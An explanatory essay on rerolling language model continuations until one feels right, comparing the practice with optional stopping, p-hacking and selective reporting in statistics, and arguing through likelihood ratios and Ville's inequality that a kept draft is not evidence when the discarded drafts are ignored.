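# Rerolling language model outputs until they feel right, compared with optional stopping and the garden of forking paths

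## How people choose among a model's continuations, and the argument to be tested

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces more text to follow it, called a continuation. Most models give different continuations when a user runs the same prompt twice, so the user can keep discarding continuations and drawing new ones until one feels right, which is called rerolling. The person who decides which continuations to keep is the curator.

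Rerolling until an output feels right is fine for many purposes, such as getting a funny limerick. But it may mislead a curator who also wants to know what is true, and who becomes more confident in a view because a model stated it persuasively on the ninth attempt. Experimental scientists worry about two practices that look similar. Optional stopping is checking the results after each batch of data and stopping when they look good, and p-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches statistical significance. Either can produce apparent support for a false claim. To see whether rerolling can do the same, it helps to know why a model gives different continuations of the same prompt.

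### How a model draws text

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A second procedure, called decoding, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Its output is stable but, according to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026), it can repeat itself because it never picks less probable tokens. The alternative is sampling, which picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.3 is picked three times in ten on average.

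Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) it has a short formula. If Q(x) is the probability that the model gives to token x, then at temperature t the decoding procedure uses

Qₜ(x) = Q(x)^(1/t) / Σ Q(y)^(1/t),

where the sum runs over all the tokens y that could come next. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) has the same operation in another form, dividing the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they were. Suppose the prompt is "The harbour closed because of the" and only three tokens are in the running:

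| Next token | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| storm | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| strike | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| curse | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A low temperature makes the most probable token even more likely to be drawn, and a temperature of 0 gives greedy decoding, which always picks that token. A high temperature gives the curse nearly one chance in five. The setting changes only how decoding uses the probabilities the model has already assigned, and adds nothing to what the model learned in training. Many systems also trim the list of possible tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

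Small differences early in a text grow, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. If the draw happens to give "curse", the following sentences will probably belong to a ghost story, and later draws are unlikely to bring back the dockers' union. Continuations diverge even when one token is much more likely than the others at each step. If the most likely token always had a probability of 0.9, only about one in 38,000 continuations of 100 tokens would follow it at every step.

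Rerunning a prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, which should make the output the same every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces these differences to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one is chosen and therefore the text that follows.

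Users of some recent models cannot adjust the temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documentation lists 1.0 as the only allowed value for that model, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. For the later Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to omit the setting. People can still reroll on these models, but they can make the outputs more or less varied only by changing the prompt.

### Base models and assistants

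How much the continuations differ also depends on how the developer trained the model. The developer first trains it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. Companies then usually train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, to make an assistant such as ChatGPT.

An assistant model answers a question, whereas a base model continues the document in which the question has just appeared. The continuation might be an answer, but it could equally be four more questions, as in an exam paper, or a forum reply from someone with the same problem. *Cyborgism* (2023), a post by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous writer janus, points out that correct answers are only a small fraction of the ways a document that opens with a question could continue. The post, a proposal for AI safety research, recommends that researchers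 use base models to extend their own thinking, with the human doing all of the steering, instead of handing whole tasks to an automated assistant.

Kees and janus prefer base models partly because further training narrows what a user can get out of a model. They describe ChatGPT as playing one limited character who tends to answer a question similarly each time. Rerolling an assistant ten times may therefore produce ten wordings of one reply, which leaves a curator much less to choose from than ten base-model continuations that can each go in a different direction. janus worked almost exclusively with base models of the GPT-3 generation, and says one reason is that there would be nothing to select from without the randomness.

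A curator who likes the first half of a continuation will often want to keep it and redraw the rest. The direct way is to put that half into the model's reply and have the model continue from there, but some assistants don't allow this. Anthropic's interface for Claude Fable 5.2, for example, returns an error when a developer tries it. The curator can instead paste the half into a new prompt and ask for the rest, though the model then treats it as text supplied by a user.

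### Rerolling and branching

janus tells in an appendix to *Cyborgism* how the method came about. In the summer of 2020 the only public way to use GPT-3, then OpenAI's new model, was a text-adventure game, AI Dungeon. janus let the model write mostly without interruption, making small edits and pressing the game's retry button when a continuation spoiled the story. The first continuation, janus found, was typically far below what the model could produce for someone lucky or patient enough to keep pressing, at fifteen seconds a press. Often several continuations of one passage were worth following, and the game had no way to keep more than one. janus saved the alternatives in linked documents, which multiplied too fast to manage, and then built a web application that ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side.

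Loom, a writing interface that stores text as a tree, followed when janus got direct access to GPT-3. Each node is a passage, and its children are different continuations of it. In the notes to *loom*, a public version of the code, socketteer lists the main operations: the user can generate any number of children from a node, edit a passage in place, bookmark or delete it, and save the tree to a file. The user can see the branches in a tree view or read a single branch from the root down as one continuous story.

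Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe models like GPT-3 as "multiverse generators" and picture text as a branching set of possible worlds. They think the same picture fits human imagination and the way people read and write stories. They also report on a branching interface that they built and tested for writing fiction.

The core of janus's practice is what janus calls "manual iterative rejection sampling". Rejection sampling is a statistical technique for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The statistician draws from an easier distribution and keeps or rejects each draw by a fixed rule, chosen so that the kept draws follow the target distribution. In janus's version, a person's judgement replaces the rule. janus generates several continuations, picks one, reads on to a new branching point, usually no more than a paragraph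 away, and repeats the process.

janus does not fix the number of continuations in advance. It depends on what janus calls a satisficing threshold, meaning the point at which a continuation is good enough to accept, and it ranges from under 5 on average to upwards of 100, depending on the situation. A threshold of this kind is a stopping rule: it decides when the drawing ends. janus never writes it down as a formula, and probably could not, since it covers the quality of the prose, the direction of the story and whatever else the curator happens to care about at that point.

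Selection on this scale can take a text far from where it would have gone otherwise. Suppose a curator wants each of ten paragraphs to have a feature that appears in one draft out of ten. If each draw had the same chance, the model would produce ten such paragraphs in a row without selection about once in ten billion attempts. A curator who rerolls each paragraph until the feature appears needs about ten drafts per paragraph, or a hundred altogether, without typing anything. This helps explain how janus could "steer the text anywhere I wished without having to write a word". janus adds that a curator can constrain any feature of the text, but only so many at a time, and the rest is unplanned.

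In one of the stories janus describes, a character began to talk about a "Loom of Time" with which people could weave possible histories together. janus forked the story, prompted another character to ask about the device, and found an operating manual for it in one of the resulting branches. janus writes that the manual expressed an idea that had been half-formed in janus's mind. janus had chosen only that the text would reveal something with the general shape of the puzzle, not that there would be a manual. According to janus, the manual matched the idea because choosing among continuations had been bringing the story into line with the curator's thoughts.

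Around the time janus began choosing from a dozen continuations at once, the writing improved so sharply that janus was at various points "almost convinced" that the company behind AI Dungeon had switched to a stronger model, or that the model was learning from the sessions. Neither had happened. The text the model was continuing had changed, because every accepted passage became part of the prompt for the next one. A run of good choices therefore made further good passages more likely, and a run of choices in one direction made more text in that direction likely too. To the person choosing, this is hard to tell apart from a model that is gradually adopting their views.

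Readers see very little of the sampled text. janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300, or 3% of the total. Anyone who read only that branch would see a continuous document with no sign of the other 9,700 pages.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is a standard way to measure whether a kept continuation gives the curator any evidence about the world. It is the probability of making an observation if a claim is true, divided by the probability of making it if the claim is false.

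If a pharmacy's sign is lit on 90% of the days when the pharmacy is open and 30% of the days when it is closed, a lit sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 for the claim that the pharmacy is open. Seeing the lit sign multiplies the odds by 3, so someone who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If a timer instead lights the sign on 90% of days, whether the pharmacy is open or closed, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The odds then stay the same, and the lit sign is no evidence that the pharmacy is open.

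A source that behaves like the timer is an indifferent sampler, which means it supports a claim equally often whether the claim is true or false. Such a source can still favour one side. For example, a model might give the storm as the cause of the harbour's closing in 60% of its continuations. It is an indifferent sampler if that rate would have been the same whatever had closed the harbour.

### The argument in five premises

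The argument against rerolling as a way of finding things out concerns a curator who has a view on some question and rerolls a model's continuations about it. It is not a criticism of people who reroll for a better story. janus describes how drawing and choosing continuations works but does not claim that a kept text is evidence for what it says, so the argument is not janus's.

1. The sampler is indifferent. On the question at issue, the model supports the claim equally often whether the claim is true or false.
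2. The curator stops when a text feels right, and what agrees with the curator's existing view feels right.
3. The curator does not count the discarded drafts.
4. The curator takes the kept text as support for the view.
5. The curator does not discount that support for the selecting that produced the text.

The conclusion is that the curator becomes more confident without gaining any evidence, and that their own rule for stopping determines which view they keep.

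Suppose two local historians disagree about why the harbour closed. One suspects a strike and the other a storm, and each puts the odds on their own explanation at 3:2. They give the same prompt to the same model, which attributes the closure to a storm in 60% of its continuations and to a strike in 30%, whatever actually happened. Each rerolls until a paragraph matches their hunch, which takes a little over three draws on average for the first historian and fewer than two for the second. Each now has a fluent paragraph, perhaps with a date and a plausible name in it, and has forgotten the others. If each gives the paragraph a likelihood ratio of 3, as they would the pharmacy's sign, their odds rise from 3:2 to 9:2, or from 60% to about 82%. They cannot both be right if only one cause closed the harbour, and the paragraph each of them kept depended on their initial hunch, not on the actual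 cause.

The effect can compound in a tree. If the historian keeps the strike paragraph and generates the next passage from it, the strike will be a given in the new continuations, and they may well feel more right than that paragraph did.

The rise in confidence is unfounded because the model is assumed to be indifferent to whether a claim is true. If a model supported true claims more often than false ones, a single unselected draft would be some evidence, and the question would be how much of that evidence remained after the curator chose among drafts. The result favors the curator's prior view because drafts that agree with that view feel right. If the curator's sense of rightness tracked the truth instead, say because a wrong date would jar, choosing by feel would be a kind of test. The last two premises are about belief. A novelist who keeps the strike paragraph for a novel and infers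 nothing from it makes no mistake, and neither does a historian who remembers the discarded drafts and gives the kept one no weight.

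## Optional stopping and p-hacking in experiments

An experimenter who compares a new drug with a placebo will almost always find some difference between the two groups, because patients vary. The p-value is the usual measure of how surprising that difference would be if the drug did nothing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) defines it as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if there were no effect and all the other assumptions behind the analysis were true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

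If the drug does nothing, luck will produce a significant result in 5% of experiments. Such a result is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of experiments on ineffective drugs that produce one. The chance that the drug is useless also depends on how plausible the drug was to begin with, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that this chance is 5%. The false-positive rate is 5% only if the experimenter chooses the number of patients beforehand, tests once and reports the outcome.

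### Testing after each batch

Suppose 10,000 research teams each test a worthless drug. Every team treats a first batch of patients and runs a test, and about 500 teams get a significant result by luck. Those teams stop and announce a discovery. The other 9,500 treat a second batch of the same size and rerun the test on both batches combined.

If all 10,000 teams had run the second test, about 500 would have had a significant result. About 170 of those had already stopped after the first test. The two tests overlap this way because the second reuses the first batch, so a chance difference in that batch also affects the combined result. The remaining 330 or so are new false positives, which bring the total to about 830, or 8.3%. A third batch brings it to about 10.7%. Each test alone has a false-positive rate of 5%, but the overall rate is higher because a team can get a false positive on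 any of the tests.

The rate can only go up, because the teams try again after a disappointing result but stop after a lucky one, before data from more patients can correct it.

In *Statistics*, a short note for doctors who run clinical trials, McPherson (1974) reported that ten tests on accumulating data raise the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. McPherson's remedy for a trial with ten planned tests is to count a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0107, which keeps the overall rate at 5%. The protocol has to state the number and timing of the tests in advance because the correct threshold depends on them. Patra and Jha's simulated experiments, with 100 tests and no correction, gave false positives 37.6% of the time.

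Without a limit on the number of tests, the false positive rate rises to 100%. As data accumulate, the average difference between the groups shrinks towards zero, but so does the difference needed for significance, and chance eventually pushes the observed difference above that threshold, though this may take an extremely long time. The statistician I. J. Good liked to say that an experimenter could exploit this by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead.

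Psychologists often run a few extra tests, though seldom without limit. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at interim results. Many of their colleagues thought this had a trivial influence on false positives. To check, Simmons et al. simulated experiments with two conditions and no real difference between them. When the simulated researcher tested after 20 observations per condition and, if the result was not significant, added ten more per condition and tested again, the false-positive rate rose to 7.7%.

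In another set of simulations, the researcher keeps testing until the result is significant or each condition has 50 observations. The false-positive rate depends on when the testing begins and how often it happens:

| New observations per condition between tests | First test at 10 per condition | First test at 20 per condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 11.5% |
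| 20 | 12.7% | 10.4% |

Waiting longer before the first significance test helps because results vary more in small samples. Simmons and colleagues also plot the p-value of one simulated experiment as its sample grows, to correct the common intuition that an effect significant in a small sample must stay significant in a larger one. An experimenter who stopped at the right moment would have had a publishable result, even though it would have lost significance with more data.

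### Other ways to reach significance

Simmons and colleagues simulated optional stopping and three other kinds of flexibility. A researcher can measure two outcomes and report whichever is significant, or their average (9.5% false positives). The researcher can also run the analysis with and without adjusting for participants' gender (11.7%), or run three conditions and report whichever comparison is significant (12.6%). Each increase over the nominal 5% looks modest, but a researcher who uses all four kinds of flexibility gets a false positive 60.7% of the time.

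The combined figure is so high because the choices multiply. Three ways of measuring the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways for gender to matter and four ways of comparing the conditions make 72 possible tests. The rate would be even higher if the tests didn't overlap heavily, but a researcher with that many chances is still more likely than not to get a statistically significant result.

Simmons and colleagues then did this with real people, asking undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania to listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or "Kalimba", an instrumental track that came free with Windows 7. The students then gave their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, those who had heard the Beatles were 20.1 years old on average, compared with 21.5 for the others (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's age, yet the experiment assigned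 students to songs at random, the analysis was a standard one, and every statement in the short report was true.

The full account, which appears later in the paper, is less impressive. The study had 34 students, not 20, and some of them heard a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles, which the first report left out. The researchers ran their analysis after roughly every ten participants and had not decided in advance when to stop. They also asked about many other things, including the square root of 100, the mother's age and whether the student would take advantage of an early-bird special. The father's age was only one of the variables they could have adjusted for, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

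As a remedy, they propose that authors set the rule for ending data collection before they start and report it, list every variable and condition, and show the results without any exclusions or adjustments. They admit that these disclosures would not reveal whole experiments that a researcher ran and never reported.

### Whether the stopping rule matters to the evidence

The "When I'm Sixty-Four" report left things out. The fault is less obvious when an experimenter reports every observation but stops collecting data once the results look good. Statisticians have argued about this for more than seventy years, and an example with a coin shows why.

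To test whether a coin is biased towards heads, a researcher tosses it 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails, the last toss being a tail. If the plan was 12 tosses, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives nine or more heads in 12 tosses, which is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin needs 12 or more tosses to reach it. This is the probability of at most two tails in the first 11 tosses, which is 67/2,048, or 3.3%. The same 12 tosses are therefore significant at the 5% level only if the researcher planned to stop at the third tail.

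The likelihood ratio does not change. To compare a coin that lands heads three times in four with a fair one, multiply by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for each head and by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for each tail:

1.5⁹ × 0.5³ ≈ 4.8.

The plan does not enter this calculation. The likelihood principle supports leaving it out, because once the statistical model is given, the likelihoods of the competing hypotheses contain all the evidence the data provide about them. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, accept the principle because data change their prior odds, the odds they started with, only through the likelihood ratio. Steele writes in *Persistent Experimenters, Stopping Rules, and Statistical Inference* that, for Bayesians, the other outcomes that might have occurred no longer matter once an outcome is observed. They do matter for the p-value, because it is the probability of a set of outcomes,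 most of which did not happen.

*Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, a recent defence of the Bayesian view, compares the experimenter to a detective, who does not weigh the evidence against a suspect differently depending on the rule for ending the investigation.

Several leading statisticians discussed the question at a meeting in 1959, whose proceedings were published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. The main speaker, Leonard Savage, an American who was one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, held that the stopping rule was irrelevant. When he first heard this idea from the British statistician George Barnard in 1952, he thought it a scandal that anyone in the profession could believe something "so patently wrong", but by 1959 he could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

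Barnard's original argument had been about privacy. An experiment's plan is the experimenter's intention, which other people cannot know, so they cannot need it to judge the results. Savage said he had never been comfortable with this argument, and Barnard himself had by then narrowed his claim. He still thought the stopping rule irrelevant to a choice among fully specified hypotheses, such as the two coins above. But he said the rule matters when a researcher wants to know whether the data fit a single hypothesis, with no definite alternative in mind. If someone sets out to prove extrasensory perception by testing until the odds against chance reach 10,000 to one, a result that took a long time to reach is very weak evidence.

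Peter Armitage, a medical statistician who had worked on trials with repeated tests and later trained McPherson, agreed with Savage that, mathematically, likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. If someone deliberately stops once the results are far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." He then asked Savage why an experimenter who can reach any level of significance by going on long enough can't also reach any posterior probability, meaning the probability a Bayesian gives the claim after seeing the data.

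### How often a false claim can reach a high likelihood ratio

Savage replied that it was as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine, and illustrated this with an urn holding either three red balls and one black or three black balls and one red. Savage wants to convince an audience that the urn is mostly red, and will keep drawing balls, returning each one, until the likelihood ratio for that claim is at least 10. The ratio starts at 1, and each red ball multiplies it by 3 while each black ball divides it by 3. Savage therefore has to reach 27, the first possible value above 10, by drawing three more reds than blacks.

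If the urn is in fact mostly black, will patience get him there? Let q be the probability that the reds ever get one ahead. Either the first ball is red, with probability 1/4, or it is black, with probability 3/4, and the reds then have to gain one ball twice over. So

q = 1/4 + (3/4)q².

The solutions are 1 and 1/3, and since black balls are more common, the right one is 1/3. Getting three ahead means getting one ahead three times, so the probability is (1/3)³ = 1/27. In the other 26 cases out of 27, Savage would never reach his target, however long he kept drawing.

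The result is a case of a general bound: a false claim reaches a likelihood ratio of k with probability at most 1/k, however the experimenter decides when to stop. The proof is short. List every possible sequence of observations that ends at the moment when the ratio first reaches k. For each sequence on the list,

(probability if the claim is true) / (probability if the claim is false) ≥ k,

so its probability if the claim is false is at most 1/k times its probability if the claim is true. Now add up the whole list. No two of these sequences can both happen, since each ends at the first moment of success, so their probabilities if the claim is true add up to at most 1. Their probabilities if the claim is false therefore add up to at most 1/k.

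An experimenter gains nothing by stopping earlier or later, or by quitting from boredom, because the list already contains every way of ever reaching k. The bound is a version of Ville's inequality (1939). de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, derives it slightly differently, from the fact that a nonnegative quantity with an average of 1 can be k or more at most 1/k of the time. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) stresses the practical advantage of a guarantee that covers every stopping rule at once, whereas corrections like McPherson's usually cover a planned schedule of tests.

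The urn gave 1/27 rather than 1/10 because the ratio jumps from 9 to 27, skipping 10. A time limit also brings the true error rate below 1/k, because it ends some experiments before their false claims would have succeeded. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that an experimenter who commits to a maximum number of observations can therefore use a threshold lower than k for the same error rate, but may lose the guarantee by going past the maximum.

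The bound makes a large difference when someone keeps checking the data. Patra and Jha also tried an e-value in the simulation where 100 uncorrected tests gave 37.6% false positives. An e-value is a measure of evidence that generalises the likelihood ratio and obeys the same bound. With a threshold of 20, the bound allows at most 5% false positives, and the e-value gave 2.2%.

This is a good answer to Armitage for the urn, and it should satisfy both Bayesians and people who care about error rates, since 1/k is an error rate. The stopping rule can still do some harm. An experimenter with a false claim who can keep observing indefinitely may be much more likely to reach a ratio of 10 than one who makes five observations, although that chance can't exceed one in ten.

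### Foregone conclusions

Armitage's own example was harder than the urn. A researcher measures a quantity whose true average is unknown, starting with a uniform prior, which treats every possible value of the average as equally likely. After n observations, the researcher's 95% interval for the true average is the observed average plus or minus about two standard errors. The standard error measures the uncertainty in an average and shrinks as n grows. The researcher keeps observing until the interval excludes zero. This is the same as waiting for a p-value below 0.05, so it is certain to happen eventually, even if the true average is zero. In that case, the researcher ends up 95% sure that the true average lies in a range that does not contain it.

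In 1996, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published a theorem giving conditions under which a Bayesian cannot be led to a foregone conclusion in this way. The main idea is that a Bayesian's present probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the data. Someone who is now 20% sure of a claim cannot also be certain that an experiment will leave them 80% sure, because the average of the later probabilities would then be 80%, not 20%.

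The same reasoning limits the probability of reaching a chosen threshold. If the claim's probability is now p, and the experiment stops when it reaches a higher probability r, then the claim must be true in at least a fraction r of the cases that reach r. But the claim is true in only a fraction p of all cases, so the probability of reaching r is at most p/r. A claim that starts at 20% therefore has at most a one in four chance of reaching 80%. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also discuss an onlooker who shares the researcher's statistical model but starts with a different prior.

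The theorem assumes that probability is countably additive. This means that if no two possibilities in an endless list can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. A stopping rule without a time limit produces such a list, since the experiment might stop after one observation, two, or any other number.

An example with two sealed envelopes shows what goes wrong without countable additivity. Each envelope contains a positive whole number, and someone considers every number equally likely for each envelope, independently of the other. Each number must have probability zero, because otherwise the probabilities of enough numbers would add up to more than 1. Yet the probability that the envelope holds some number is 1, which the zeros do not add up to, so countable additivity fails. If this person opens the first envelope and finds 7,000,000,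 they will be almost certain that the second number is larger, because only finitely many numbers are that small. They would conclude the same from any number in the first envelope, and if they opened the second envelope first, they would be just as sure that the first number was larger. So they know before opening either envelope that they will come to believe the other one holds the larger number.

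A uniform prior over all possible averages has the same defect. It spreads belief evenly over an infinite range, so it cannot assign ordinary probabilities that sum to 1. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld use an improper prior to show that their result depends on countable additivity.

In his own reply to Armitage, Savage imagined trying to convince someone that an average was positive when it was negative. That person had a proper prior spread broadly around zero. Averaged over the negative values, weighted by that prior, the probability of raising the person's odds that the average was positive tenfold is at most one in ten. Savage conceded that a determined experimenter was almost sure to succeed if the true average was only very slightly negative, but he argued that the person had started out very sure that the average was not that close to zero.

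The strength of that defence depends on the prior. David Cox, another British statistician at the meeting, objected that using a broad prior partly prejudges the question, because it gives very little probability to values close to zero. He argued that the analysis therefore addresses a different question from whether the data are consistent with zero. Savage accepted that a naive prior may misrepresent what someone believes, but thought the solution was to find a better prior, not to go back to p-values.

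### Priors that nobody quite believes

The dispute has since moved to the priors that researchers use in practice. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping was no problem for Bayesians. He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect whose size was drawn from the prior. Each experiment ran until the odds reached ten to one in either direction or it had 25 observations. Whatever the final odds were, they were about right despite the optional stopping. For example, among experiments that ended at ten to one for an effect, about ten times as many had an effect as had none.

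de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated the simulation and got the same result. They then looked at where the effect sizes came from. Many psychologists use a default prior, which they choose because it is standard or has convenient mathematical properties and not because they believe it. One popular default for the size of an effect is the Cauchy distribution, which gives a lot of probability to extreme values. In an example about a fertiliser, de Heide and Grünwald point out that it would give slightly more than one chance in twenty that maize which normally grows two metres tall will grow at least six metres taller. If nobody expects effects like that, then it is not very reassuring that the odds are right on average across them.

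So they fixed the effect at a plausible size, with simulated wheat plants averaging 100 centimetres with the old fertiliser and 130 with the new one. The reported odds were slightly off when the sample size was chosen in advance, and much further off with optional stopping. Experiments that stopped early reported odds that were, on average, well above what the counts supported. Other plausible effect sizes gave similar results.

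Some default priors also depend on the design of the experiment, such as the doses given to the plants so far. A researcher who planned 40 pots and looks at the results after 23 has two priors to choose from, and no good reason to prefer either. De Heide and Grünwald checked how seriously people took another default, a standard prior for the bias of a coin. They offered several Bayesians who used it a bet that was favourable under that prior, but most refused. The Bayesians would have won 11 cents if the coin almost always landed the same way, and paid a dollar if it was very nearly fair.

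The proof of the 1/k bound needs a definite probability for each sequence if the claim is false. "The urn has three black balls and one red" supplies one, but "the average is not positive" does not, because it covers many possible averages. A Bayesian uses a prior to average the probabilities over these possibilities. The bound then holds for the averaged probabilities but may fail for a particular possibility, as it did for Savage's slightly negative average. De Heide and Grünwald show that with a suitable prior the bound still holds in some special cases, including a standard Bayesian test for comparing averages, but not in general.

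Bayesians can safely ignore the stopping rule only if they believe their priors, or if their hypotheses are as definite as those in Savage's two-urn example. This does not make the p-value a better guide when stopping is unplanned.

### Mayo's objection

The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the slogan for a more basic reason. In a 2013 post, *Who is allowed to cheat?*, she recalls hearing Good's joke about the plane too many times and telling him that its lesson was backwards. She argues that someone who uses p-values properly must report the error rate of the whole procedure, including all the earlier tests, while a Bayesian is free to ignore those tests. She asked Good why the joke didn't show that the Bayesian is allowed to cheat. To her surprise, he said he had never thought of it like that.

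Mayo argues that a claim has passed a good test only if the test would probably have exposed the claim had it been false. She calls this severity. If an experimenter resolves to continue until the result is significant, the procedure can only end in success, so success is not evidence for the claim. This also answers Barnard's point about privacy, because even if the resolution to continue is private, its effects on what the experimenter does in the laboratory and on how often the procedure leads to error are not.

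Critics reply that this makes the evidence depend on things that never happened. They object that an honest researcher who planned 100 observations and got a p-value of 0.02 would have to report a higher one after admitting that they might have collected more data if the result had been disappointing. Mayo calls this a caricature. In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), where QRPs are questionable research practices, she writes that the planned result stands because the researcher did not collect more data.

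That seems right for a researcher who was merely tempted to test again, but it is harder to accept for one who would reliably have done so. Of the 830 false discoveries among the 10,000 drug trials, 500 came at the first test. Those teams had no reason to test again and could truthfully say they tested once. But their procedure still had a false-positive rate of 8.3%, which a reader could not detect from any single report.

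Mayo and the Bayesians disagree less about the urn than their language suggests. A false claim is unlikely to reach a ratio of 27 in a long, fully reported series of draws, so a claim that does has passed a fairly severe test by Mayo's standard. They disagree mainly about vague hypotheses and borrowed priors, where there may be no guarantee that false claims rarely reach high ratios.

The guarantee also requires the experimenter to state the claim before seeing the data. Afterwards, anyone can get an enormous likelihood ratio by choosing a claim that fits the data. For example, after 12 coin tosses, the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce that exact sequence has a likelihood ratio of 4,096 against the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's "garden of forking paths" refers to subtler ways of fitting a claim to the data.

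### Stopping early and leaving results out

This argument assumes that the experimenter reports everything. Armitage's experimenter stops at a convenient moment but hides nothing, and the detective who stops investigating still has the whole file. No Bayesian would defend relying on that file if the detective had thrown away every clue that pointed to someone else.

Suppose Savage's urn is mostly black and he draws until he has three red balls, but shows the audience only the red ones. He always succeeds eventually, after 12 draws on average. An audience that believes it has seen every draw will multiply 3 × 3 × 3 and get a ratio of 27 in favour of the false claim. When Savage had to show every ball, he could reach that ratio only once in 27 attempts. If he took exactly 12 draws, the full record is three reds and nine blacks, which gives a ratio of 1/729, overwhelming evidence that the urn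 is mostly black.

The proof of the 1/k bound no longer applies, because it sums the probabilities of complete sequences of draws, and "red, red, red" is not the complete sequence. An audience that knew the rule would ignore the red balls, since either urn would have produced them.

Optional stopping and selective reporting are therefore different faults, even though one researcher often commits both. Optional stopping means using the results to decide when to stop collecting data, and keeping all the data collected. The "When I'm Sixty-Four" study did this by testing after every ten students. Selective reporting means choosing which results to report based on what they show. The study did this by leaving out "Hot Potato" and most of the questions. Patra and Jha also distinguish the two, listing the monitoring of results and the selection of what to report as separate parts of a study's design,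 each of which can invalidate the statistics.

In *Statistical “reforms” without philosophy are blind (v update)* (2015), Mayo counts stopping rules, cherry-picking and multiple testing as "biasing selection effects". She considers it an advantage of p-values that they change with all three, while likelihood ratios do not. Her description of p-values is fair, and she is right that stopping rules don't change likelihood ratios, but cherry-picking can. The ratio for the three red balls is 27 only if they were the only draws. The likelihood principle applies to the data the experimenter actually obtained, including any unreported draws, and to how the reported data were selected.

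But Bayesian statistics does not protect a reader who never learns about the missing data. Simmons and colleagues rejected it as a remedy for flexible analysis, partly because it gives researchers more analyses to try and a prior to adjust. A likelihood ratio calculated from the two songs in the published report would have been just as misleading as the p-value.

A curator who rerolls until a continuation feels right resembles an optional stopper in that the results determine when sampling ends. If the curator weighs all ten drafts, stopping at the tenth does not change their combined likelihood ratio. But a curator who keeps the tenth draft and forgets the other nine has hidden unfavorable evidence from themselves.

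## What a kept continuation is evidence of

We can use the two historians and their closed harbour to work out how much the hidden drafts matter. For simplicity, suppose that either a strike or a storm closed the harbour, and that every continuation gives one or the other as the cause. The first historian, who suspects a strike, rerolls until a continuation gives a strike as the cause.

Suppose a model produces strike paragraphs half the time and storm paragraphs the other half, whatever actually happened. The chance that five draws are all storm paragraphs is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%, so the historian has a 96.9% chance of getting at least one strike paragraph. If only 10% of the model's continuations are strike paragraphs, the historian needs more draws, but twenty will still include at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 87.8%.

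The second historian, who suspects a storm, can do the same. When the model splits evenly, a storm paragraph also turns up within five draws 96.9% of the time. Neither paragraph is evidence, because each historian's chance of getting the one they wanted was the same whichever cause was real, so the likelihood ratio is 0.969/0.969 = 1. With the model that seldom mentions strikes, the second historian is much more likely than the first to get the paragraph they want, but the first historian's ratio is still 0.878/0.878 = 1.

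The kept paragraph is, however, good evidence of who was rerolling. Anyone who finds a strike paragraph on the historians' shared computer can confidently guess which of them left it there. *The Bottom Line*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a similar case. Two people each own a box, and one of the boxes holds a diamond. They bid to hire a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that the winning bidder's box holds the diamond and then fills in reasons above. Yudkowsky argues that this conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. Someone who examined the boxes first might write the same sentence, but it would depend on what the boxes were like.

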